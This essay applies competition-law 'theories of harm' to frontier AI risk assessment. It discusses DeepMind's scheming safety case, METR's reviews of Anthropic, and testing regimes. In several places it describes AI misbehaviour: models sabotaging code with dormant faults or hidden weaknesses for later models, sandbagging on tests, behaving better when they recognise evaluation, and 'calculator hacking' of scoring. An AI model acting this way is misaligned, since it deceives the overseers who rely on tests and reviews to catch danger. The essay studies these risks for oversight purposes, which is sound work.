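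The reply is much less convincing for a theory that a model will conceal its aims for years and then seize control of something important. Experts disagree about which steps such a plan would require, so showing that one step fails may not refute the theory. DeepMind's critics, for example, rejected the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. Writing the theory out would still show where experts disagree, but authors shouldn't claim it is as easy to refute as a theory about software updates.

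### Do the results carry over to real use?

Even a fair test can be a poor guide to what happens outside it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done entirely on a computer from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. This is a large effect, whereas the other biology trial found no clear effect on its main outcome. The two studies used different tasks, so neither result can be used to support a threat model that depends on the kind of skill tested in the other.

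The set-up around a model also affects its measured safety. Gringras found that turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. He also tried a program that splits a task into parts for several copies of a model. On the same questions about flattery, the program lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. He concludes that developers need to test each configuration they intend to use.

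Whoever writes a theory of harm can respond by limiting it to a particular configuration and period. RobotCorp's draft safety case covers three months, and if the company replaces the model, the new one can't add code to the company's products until RobotCorp has rechecked the case. Similarly, the clinic company could run its trial in the reviewers' ordinary queue at the full new volume, and repeat the trial whenever it changed the agent.

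Predicting what will happen in real use and then checking is better still. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as their forecast of the new model's rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the data from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

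The forecasts were specific enough to check, and the results were mixed. Across several releases, when a kind of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. But the data did not support a preregistered hypothesis that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the process that scores the model. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved. Engineers may be able to reduce these differences.

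An error of that size would matter in the clinic example, where the total predicted increase is 20-fold. The company could replay last year's change requests through the agent to estimate how often it introduces serious defects. But it should not abandon the theory based on that estimate alone unless the result leaves a wide margin for error.

### A model that knows it is being tested

The hardest objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Realistic tests reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected they were being tested about as often in the simulation as in real conversations, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

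Another reply is to test something other than the model. A model may recognise its tests, and in RobotCorp's case Barrett and colleagues rate this danger as high for the argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities, but inapplicable to the arguments that rely on outside controls. The trial with planted defects similarly measures how well the reviewers perform, so the agent can't improve their score by behaving well during the trial.

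A trial with ordinary mistakes is better evidence for a theory about accidents than for one about sabotage, because an agent that wanted to cause an outage would write defects that reviewers find hard to spot. Sabotage therefore needs its own theory, tested with defects planted by people or other AI systems trying to get them past the reviewers. Simulation isn't a substitute, because it may miss rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT traffic. An agent that made 50,000 changes a year and sabotaged that share of them would do so once or twice a year.

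Staged release helps against sabotage too, since it can stop a fault whatever the author's motive. But the fault has to appear while only the first few clinics have the update. A saboteur could write a fault that does nothing until a set date, by which time every clinic has the update. A trial of staged release should include some dormant planted faults, and the plan should state in advance how many the company must catch.

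## Would theories of harm make AI risk arguments easier to contest?

The clinic software company could plant its defects, follow its plan and show nobody the results. Its theory of harm would be easy to refute, but only the company would have the evidence to do it. To contest the theory, a clinic would need the trial records, a right to object, and enough time to do so before the agent started work. Presenting the argument as a theory of harm does not give the clinic any of these.

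The form of the argument does affect what the clinic could do with the records. If the company had said only that the agent was safe, the clinic would hardly know where to start, even with every record. With the theory, it would know to look for the share of planted defects that reviewers missed. The clinic could also dispute parts of the theory without any records. It knows better than a software company how long it can treat patients without their notes, so it might object that an outage becomes dangerous after two hours, not four.

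### What procedure adds in a merger case

In merger control, the CMA and the European Commission can demand information and fine companies that withhold it. Before reaching a final decision against a merger, the authority gives the companies its provisional case in writing, lets them or their advisers see the main evidence, and hears their reply. It must then give reasons for its decision, which the companies can challenge in court.

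Courts enforce these rights even when the theory of harm may be correct. In 2013 the Commission blocked the parcel company UPS from buying its rival TNT Express, relying partly on an economic model of the merger's effect on prices. It had changed the model late in the investigation and had not shown UPS the final version. The General Court annulled the decision for that reason in 2017, after FedEx had already bought TNT, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2019. UPS only had to show that seeing the final model might have helped it defend itself, not that the model was wrong.

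Competitors and customers have weaker rights, but they can comment and sometimes sue. Impala, an association of independent record companies, challenged the clearance of Sony and BMG's merger in court. The lower EU court annulled the clearance, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2008.

Most of these rights protect the companies that want to merge, because the authority makes the accusation and can stop the deal. In frontier AI, the developer writes the argument, holds the evidence and usually decides whether to release the model, so a right of reply would help it little. People who doubt the developer's argument are the ones who lack something like access to the file. A regulator that copied merger procedure exactly would therefore protect the developer, when it is the doubters who need protection.

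### Which of these rights exist for frontier AI

| Procedural support | UK and EU merger cases | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel information | Both authorities have it | The European Commission has it; the Californian and New York laws rely mostly on what developers must publish or report |
| Written objections | The companies receive the authority's provisional case | The Commission must send a developer preliminary findings before fining it |
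| Access to the evidence | The companies or their outside advisers see the main evidence | Outsiders see what the developer publishes or agrees to share |
| Replies | The companies respond in writing and at hearings, and others can comment | A developer can answer the Commission, but critics have no general right to an answer from a developer |
| Reasoned decision | The authority gives reasons and publishes a version without business secrets | Developers publish their own reasoning; none of these laws requires a regulator to approve a release |
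| Appeal | The Competition Appeal Tribunal or the EU courts | EU courts can review the Commission's decisions, but these laws create no appeal against a developer's decision to release a model |

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers that sign the code of practice also agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, with exceptions, such as when a developer searches for evaluators and finds none.

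The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the Commission to a systemic risk. An alert has to describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons, so the panel could write it as a theory of harm. The developer would then face an accusation chosen by the panel, and the Commission can demand the evidence. This is probably the best place in current law to try using theories of harm.

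California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact sensitive information but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The law also protects staff who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

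Neither state requires a developer to have its argument reviewed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic describes its own legislative proposal as going further than both states' laws, because it would require regular risk reports and a published review by at least one independent evaluator. California may go further too. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the proposed Assure Act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. The effect of the existing law will also depend heavily on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI policy elsewhere.

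Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now at version 3.4, commits the company to publishing its Risk Reports, but the policy is voluntary and the company can rewrite it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of Anthropic's directors, may ask for an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi wrote about it. The report includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. Claude's review may catch mistakes, but a model is hardly an independent judge of whether models like it are misaligned.

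### Six reviewers and almost no access

The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case is a good test of how far critics can get without procedural rights. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a team of six, led by Stephen Barrett, who each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of work for one person. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the team worked from published documents.

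The reviewers developed their own risk pathways to test whether DeepMind's account was complete. In some, a model weakens the company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this deliberately, or staff might rely on it too much. In others, a model causes harm directly, through its own misaligned actions or because human error leaves it working in unsafe conditions. The reviewers concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment.

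They then looked for real events that contradicted DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. Besides the CrowdStrike outage, they cited another failure that involved no concealment, a faulty software update at the American trading firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, the update sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

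The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of a loss above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight lost less than $500 million. The example shows how quickly controls can fail, but not that severe harm can happen without stealth. The CrowdStrike outage does meet the threshold, since the reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone.

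DeepMind could still reject both examples. In another paper, it describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers rightly reply that DeepMind must at least specify the scale of harm that its safety case covers.

The reviewers also judged how well the test results supported the claims. They considered whether the tasks measured the right abilities, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had clearly done badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. They found moderate support for the claims that the model lacked stealth and situational awareness on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the same claims in deployment. The two people who did this work valued its discipline but didn't find its output directly useful.

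Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, each of which attacks a part of the argument that DeepMind could not do without:

- **Tests:** The tests cannot show that the model lacks dangerous abilities. Besides the weaknesses that DeepMind had acknowledged, such as possible sandbagging, they overlap with each other.
- **Human oversight:** DeepMind does not specify what its oversight consists of. Reviewers of AI work may trust it too readily, tire of false alarms, run short of time or fall for manipulation.
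- **Reliance on the product alone:** Like Feakins and colleagues, the team argues that tests of a finished model are not enough without evidence of how the organisation develops and manages its systems.

An explicit theory of harm would have exposed some of these problems before DeepMind published, but not others.

| Problem the reviewers found | Would a theory of harm have exposed it sooner? |
|---|---|
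| DeepMind did not define severe harm | Yes, because the author must specify the harm |
| "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Yes, because the route to harm depends on which systems the model can reach |
| Severe harm may not require great stealth | Probably, because the steps by which a faulty update spreads include none that needs stealth |
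| It is unclear whether the case covers mistakes, or misuse combined with scheming | Only if someone wrote a theory about them |
| The model may have done badly on purpose | Probably not, because this is a doubt about the evidence |
| It is unclear whether the safety case influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 | No, because only the company can answer this |

A theory of harm might not have saved the reviewers much time, because they noticed many of the problems on first reading, before their structured analysis, and the more experienced reviewers noticed more. But they then spent effort working out risk pathways and describing the system, because DeepMind had not supplied this material. They suggest that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the material first. Requiring a theory of harm would have a similar effect, because the developer would have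 to do this work before the review began.

### What METR learned from access

Outside auditors need definite claims to test, however much access they have. DeepMind's reviewers had a fairly clear argument but little access, while METR has had much better access to Anthropic but often less definite claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people are discussing outside auditors before there is enough for them to audit. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

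METR and Anthropic have been developing their arrangement since a pilot in 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the original report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and a revised version. METR could therefore influence the argument while Anthropic could still change it, as companies can influence the CMA's argument after its provisional findings.

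The most specific criticism came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report about AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake that is hard to catch without seeing the answers themselves.

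METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A theory of harm might have revealed this omission earlier, because an author who listed full automation as a step would have had to consider whether the harm could happen without it.

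Jurkovic and colleagues reached a similarly mixed verdict in October on Anthropic's assessment of misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the strength of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

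Two sides can rate a risk as "low" for different reasons, and the difference matters more than the shared rating. For example, in the pathway where a model hides weaknesses in code for later models to use, Anthropic could argue that its model would not want to do this, lacks the skill to do it unseen, and would trigger the monitors if it tried. If only the lack of skill is convincing, the argument will fail for a more skilful model, even if the company's monitors work as well as before. The shared rating conceals this, but a theory of harm that set out each step would reveal it, because both sides would have to say which step they thought would fail.

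The METR team also saw examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the team to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers could not have discovered this from the published argument, however clear its structure. When a company chooses what to withhold, the published evidence may give a better impression than the full evidence would.

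The public did at least learn from the review which direction the missing examples pointed in. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. That reflects well on both, but a critic should not depend on the goodwill of the company under review, and merging companies cannot veto the CMA's findings. The October review was also relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal report, so the team had much less access than METR staff would soon receive.

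### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. It also gave them computers and office space. The company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

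A developer can remove information from what outside assessors publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly how much they are missing, but they cannot check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions. This is a serious limit because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

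Wider access led to a substantive disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A critic who knew only the final risk rating would have had no reason to raise this possibility.

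Companies can avoid heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of AI agents operating inside companies without permission. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how far AI can improve itself without people, and control of the pace of progress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that every frontier developer would have to give the evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. The government could also block the release or internal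 use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants the government to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that officials don't decide arbitrarily or in secret.

This combination would supply much of what AI critics lack. Evaluators inside the company could find the evidence, and an authority outside it could make a reasoned decision. A theory of harm would connect the two, because the authority would have to tell the developer which harm it feared and how that harm could come about, and the developer could respond. Without a theory of harm, even a well-run process could end with the authority deciding that a model seemed too dangerous. That decision would be as hard to contest as a developer's decision that the model seemed safe enough.

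Congress may not pass such a law soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation of AI. For now, embedded evaluation at Anthropic depends on the company's own commitment.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is no check at all, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

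METR's reviews answer part of this criticism, because METR called its host's report far from adequate rather than simply approving it. But METR's lack of authority is a more serious problem. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Evaluators who know that the company could end their access may soften a criticism without being asked. A law could remove that pressure by letting a regulator choose and pay the evaluators and forbidding companies to dismiss them.

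### Secrecy, speed and control of the evidence

A detailed theory of harm can be dangerous. If it concerns a biological weapon, the steps that critics most need to examine may also be the most useful to an attacker. DeepMind's reviewers recommend controlled disclosure for such cases. The developer would say that further evidence exists, explain what part it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. In the public version, the developer might say that a model helps novices with one difficult laboratory step, without naming the step.

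Competition authorities already disclose evidence in layers like this. In the CMA's Microsoft case, only outside advisers saw the confidential findings. Layering can also make a theory harder to assess, as in the Booking judgment, whose public version hid the figures people needed to do so. Fewer people should see a method for making a pathogen than see confidential prices, because the method may stay dangerous for decades, while last year's prices soon lose their commercial value.

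Some AI secrets resemble business secrets more than weapon designs. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster progress by those developers could also be a danger, but reviewers from universities or public bodies have no competing model to improve, so they could presumably see much of this information at little risk.

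Time is a harder problem to solve. DeepMind's case covered the model's immediate successors for four months, and one round of outside review took three months. Most of the delay came from the reviewers working part-time. Each of the six spent about 13 working days on the review, so a full-time team of the same size could have finished in just under three weeks. Even that is longer than the 14 days Anthropic now waits after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. For a much more capable model, Amodei suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would allow time for a reply and a second round of review.

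What happens when a deadline passes matters as much as how long it is. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed American framework under which CAISI, a government centre that tests AI models, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation was late. The institute pointed out that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A developer could also gain by answering questions slowly. Competition authorities can often pause their deadlines when companies fail to supply information, which removes most of that incentive to delay.

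Theories of harm could shorten later reviews. When the clinic company replaces its coding agent, reviewers don't have to reconsider how updates spread or how long a clinic can manage without records. They can repeat the trial with planted defects and check whether the number of changes has risen. But if the new agent can also alter the release system, the old theory omits an important route to harm and they need to write another. Someone therefore has to check for such changes before reusing a theory.

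A better argument structure does least to address the objection that developers control the evidence, but outsiders can still challenge claims about the wider world, as DeepMind's reviewers did. For example, Anthropic claims in its August report that its threat modelling is sufficient. Anyone who can describe a plausible pathway that the modelling omits can dispute that claim without seeing internal documents.

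Courts may give some critics access to a developer's records. As Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. An injured person who sues in the United States can usually demand relevant documents from the company. A theory of harm would help that person too, because they have to show how the company's conduct led to the injury. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, so it is a poor substitute for reviewing the risk of a catastrophe beforehand.

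A regulator could instead reduce what a developer gains by withholding evidence. The European Commission lost the UPS case because it had relied on a model that UPS had not seen. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could still withhold test results, but its argument could rely only on results that an independent reviewer had been allowed to examine.

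## What follows if every stated theory of harm fails?

Suppose an independent reviewer has examined all of a developer's evidence and every theory of harm has failed. In merger control, the companies could then merge. The European Commission has approved over 99 per cent of past mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). Approval by default is reasonable there because most mergers are harmless and the damage from a mistaken approval is usually partly reversible. New rivals may enter the market, and the authority can still act against the merged firm if it abuses its position.

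The default is harder to defend when the possible harm is new, rare or catastrophic. For a new harm, there aren't decades of cases from which to compile a list of likely mechanisms. If the harm is also rare, years may pass before an accident exposes a gap in the list, and if it is catastrophic, that accident may itself be the catastrophe.

### Risk that no theory covers

A model might carry a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, with 0.8 percentage points from routes covered by the stated theories of harm and 0.2 from routes nobody has described. Suppose the developer tests every theory, fixes the problems it finds and cuts the covered risk tenfold, to 0.08 points. The total would then be 0.28 per cent, with more than two-thirds of it from undescribed routes. Even eliminating the covered risk would leave 0.2 per cent, so the developer could not meet a limit of 0.1 per cent by working on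 the stated theories alone.

In general, if *R* is the original risk, *c* is the share of it that the theories cover, and *k* is the factor by which the developer reduces that share, then:

remaining risk = *R* × (1 − *c* + *c*/*k*)

| Share of the original 1% risk that the theories cover | Remaining risk after a tenfold cut in the listed part | Remaining risk after a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
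| 80% | 0.28% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 95% | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.02% |

Raising coverage from 80 to 90 per cent reduces total risk more than improving a tenfold cut to a hundredfold one. A developer that has already tested the obvious theories carefully may therefore gain more from looking for new theories than from retesting the old ones.

Jackson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about risk models. If modellers choose a few scenarios from a vast range, adding up the risk from those scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help a developer compare safeguards, but it is poorly suited to showing that an AI model is safe enough. Nobody has an objective way to tell when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity.

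The arithmetic holds only if work on the listed theories does nothing to reduce the risk from unlisted ones, which is often too pessimistic. A model that is too weak to complete any listed route is probably too weak for many unlisted ones. Some safeguards also reduce the risk from routes nobody has identified. For example, if risk were proportional to use, giving the model to a tenth as many users would cut the remaining 0.28 per cent to 0.028 per cent. A developer could therefore meet the limit, but only with evidence or safeguards that also cover unlisted routes.

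### How likely does the harm have to be?

An authority's power to stop something also depends on how likely the harm must be. In a British merger review, the threshold is deliberately lower in the first phase, which requires a realistic prospect of harm, than in the second, which requires harm to be more likely than not. The Competition and Markets Authority has wide discretion over whether to refer a merger for in-depth investigation when it puts the probability of harm below 50 per cent.

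The CMA is also more cautious about the counterfactual in the first phase. If several futures without the merger are realistic, it picks the one in which the two companies would compete hardest with each other. If the companies argue that one of them would have left the market anyway, they need compelling evidence that this was inevitable. In the second phase, the CMA considers what was most likely in both situations. Caution does less harm in the first phase because it usually leads to a longer investigation rather than a ban.

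EU judges have disagreed about how high the final threshold should be. In May 2016, the European Commission blocked the mobile network Three from buying its rival O2 in the United Kingdom. The General Court annulled that decision in 2020 because it thought the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition. In July 2023, the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment in *CK Telecoms* and sent the case back to it. *The General Court must rule once more* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) explains that merger control involves predicting the future, which rules out a particularly high standard of proof.

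The Commission therefore has to show only that significant harm to competition is more likely than not. The European Union's *The Standard and the Burden of Proof in Competition Law Cases* (2024) says that the same standard applies to every theory of harm, and to both approvals and prohibitions. A long causal chain like the one in Tetra Laval is harder to prove, but it doesn't have to meet a higher standard.

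This standard would make it impossible to stop a model because of a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even if the regulator had perfect evidence that the chance was exactly 1 per cent, it would have to let the release go ahead, because there would be a 99 per cent chance of no catastrophe. More evidence would only make the regulator more certain that catastrophe was unlikely.

The solution is to separate what an authority has to prove from how convincing the proof must be. Lawyers often confuse the two, as Kalintiri (2020) points out in *Substantive Legal Tests and Standard of Proof*. An authority might have to prove, for example, that conduct could cause harm, probably will, or certainly will. A regulator could keep the ordinary standard of proof but change what it has to prove, by asking whether it is more likely than not that the yearly risk exceeds 0.1 per cent. Strong evidence of a 1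 per cent risk would then be enough to stop the release.

Competition authorities already work with different thresholds of harm. For some practices by dominant firms, the Commission only has to show that the practice is capable of shutting out rivals. For agreements such as price-fixing cartels, it doesn't have to show any effect on the market, because the nature of the agreement is enough. The CMA can also consider how much a market matters to customers when it decides whether a loss of competition is substantial, as it did for groceries in the Sainsbury's and Asda case. This changes how much harm the CMA has to find, but doesn't change how likely the harm must be.

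A regulator could instead limit expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The choice matters a great deal, as three hypothetical models show.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the harm | 60% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Deaths if it happens | 5 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 3 | 100 | 500 |
| Is the harm more likely than not? | Yes, so stop | No | No |
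| Is there more than a 0.1% chance of at least 1,000 deaths? | No | Yes, so stop | No |
| Are there more than 10 expected deaths? | No | Yes, so stop | Yes, so stop |

The merger standard would stop only the model with the fewest expected deaths. A limit on probability is simpler to apply than a limit on expected harm, but it would let through the most dangerous model in the table. A regulator could fix this by setting lower probability limits for larger disasters. A limit on expected harm automatically accounts for the size of a disaster, but it depends on estimates of how many people an unprecedented disaster would kill, and those estimates may be little better than guesses.

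Disputes about the probability itself create a further difficulty. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a model's yearly risk is 1 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance that it is practically zero. The average estimate is 0.4 per cent, four times the limit of 0.1 per cent. But the risk is more likely than not to be below the limit, so the model passes, even if the developer has the burden of proof. For catastrophic harm, the regulator should either compare the average estimate with the limit or require the developer to show with much more than 60 per cent confidence that the risk is below it.

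### Who should have to prove what?

In law, the legal burden of proof determines which side loses if a question is unresolved, and it stays with the same side throughout. A separate evidentiary burden, which can move back and forth, determines who has to produce evidence at a particular stage.

In EU merger control, the Commission bears the legal burden of proof for every decision, including approvals, because the law presumes neither that mergers are harmful nor that they are harmless. The companies hold most of the evidence, so the EU still expects them to supply information and, as the CMA does, to prove any savings they claim. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer, which also holds most of the evidence.

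To see how the choice of rule matters, suppose several electricity companies want to use the same AI agent to balance supply and demand. University engineers suspect that one false reading could make every copy disconnect its region at the same time. In a simulator, three copies do make the same mistake. The engineers can't say how likely this is on a real network, because they have no access to the agent's actual controls.

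If the authority must prove harm, this theory will probably fail for lack of evidence. This rule prevents officials from banning a useful system on a hunch. It works tolerably well in merger control, where authorities can compel companies to hand over documents and the harm is common enough to study. A regulator that could neither compel documents nor study past harms would often lose to a developer that had not investigated the problem.

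A safety case usually starts from the rule that the developer must prove safety, so the developer can't benefit from failing to investigate. Taken literally, the rule would require the developer to rule out every route to a blackout, which no set of tests can do. The rule is workable only if the regulator defines "safe enough" and accepts less than certainty.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose that developers document how they manage risks, and use negligence law to explain what developers could be required to do. In 1932 an American court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. This approach gives developers a duty to take reasonable precautions, which can include precautions against unlikely accidents, without requiring them to prove that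 nothing will go wrong. However, compensation is an inadequate deterrent if the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Kierans and colleagues note that American law caps the liability of nuclear operators, so the possible damage exceeds the compensation available.

Under a mixed rule, the engineers would only have to show that their theory was plausible, and the developer would then have to answer it. The simulator result would probably be enough to show plausibility. The developer could respond with tests on the real control software, or limit how many regions one kind of agent controls. If it did neither, the regulator could refuse permission for that use without proving that a blackout was likely.

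Competition law has precedents for this. In a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice held that one side's evidence may require the other to give an explanation, and that without one the court may treat the point as proved. Mondaq's *Draft EU merger guidelines formalising a decade of enforcement practice* reports that the Commission's 2026 draft merger guidelines were the first to expressly require the Commission to prove harm and the companies to substantiate benefits. Weil's *Scale on up* reports that the companies' burden under the draft would grow with the seriousness and certainty of the harm. A regulator could similarly demand more confidence from a developer when the theory concerns thousands of deaths than when it concerns a few hours without appointments.

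*Scale lauded in EU's new merger stance* (Crofts and Hirst, 2026) reports that some economists and lawyers objected to an "asymmetry" in the draft, because benefits might be harder to prove than harm, which would make it easier for the Commission to block deals. A mixed rule for AI would face the same objection. But an equal standard is fair only if the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. Wrongly delaying an AI model for three months is usually much less bad than wrongly permitting a catastrophe, although the difference shrinks if the model would save many lives.

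The mixed rule is the best of the three for theories that someone has stated. It encourages outsiders to describe specific routes, and it requires the developer, which has the evidence, to answer them. But once the developer has answered every theory, the 0.2 percentage points from unlisted routes remain. The regulator therefore also needs to require measures that do not depend on any particular theory, such as a search for new routes, limits on early use and a reliable way to withdraw the model.

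### The case for precaution

Lianos, in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, argues that competition authorities should themselves take a more precautionary approach to AI and other fast-changing technologies. These authorities normally use risk management, which compares the costs and benefits of a decision, each weighted by its probability. This works when they know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. It works less well when they have no basis for the probabilities, and worse still when they don't know all the possible outcomes, as with unlisted routes.

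Lianos also doubts that ordinary methods suit complex systems, where small changes can reinforce themselves until the whole system shifts suddenly and perhaps permanently. An analyst who focuses on typical outcomes will underestimate the harm from rare, severe ones.

The precautionary principle allows an authority to act on credible evidence of a threat before it can prove that harm will follow. In its weak form, uncertainty about a serious risk is not normally a reason to do nothing. In its strong form, the authority must act once the threat passes a minimum level. Lianos describes several ways to apply the principle, including giving more weight to evidence of serious and irreversible harm, preferring false alarms to missed dangers, and making cautious assumptions where information is missing. The authority would introduce its measures in steps to learn from each one.

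Lianos is concerned with harm to competition, such as a few companies gaining control of important technologies. The argument is stronger for catastrophic harm. A government can regulate or break up a monopoly it failed to prevent, though at considerable cost, but it cannot bring back people who have died.

A precautionary theory of harm can be specific. Economists have long worried that pricing software could keep prices high without any agreement among its users. Lianos describes a 2015 result by Bruno Salcedo, who found that competing firms would end up with monopoly profits if four conditions held at once: their software responds to the market, it stays fixed in the short run, rivals can decode it, and the firms can revise it over time. An authority could take this theory seriously before seeing a real case, and drop it for a market in which rivals can't decode each other's software.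 Other routes to high prices might remain, and economists later simulated one in which the software learns by trial and error.

The main objection to precaution is that a weak theory of harm could block a useful system. Almost any powerful model has some conceivable route to disaster, and a company could submit one theory after another to delay a competitor's release. Blocking a model can also lead to deaths, so an authority that had to prevent every credible threat might be forbidden both to allow a medical model and to withhold it.

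A calculation shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose a medical model would save 50 lives a year, but one theory of harm predicts that it could cause a catastrophe killing 10,000 people. Experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent (100 expected deaths) and an 80 per cent chance that it is 0.1 per cent (10 expected deaths), which averages to 28 expected deaths a year. A three-month test would reveal which risk is correct.

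| Decision | Expected lives saved in the first year, minus expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Block the model | 0 |
| Release it without a test | 22 |
| Test it first, and release it only if the risk is 0.1% | 24 |
| Release it during the test, and withdraw it if the risk is 1% | 29.5 |

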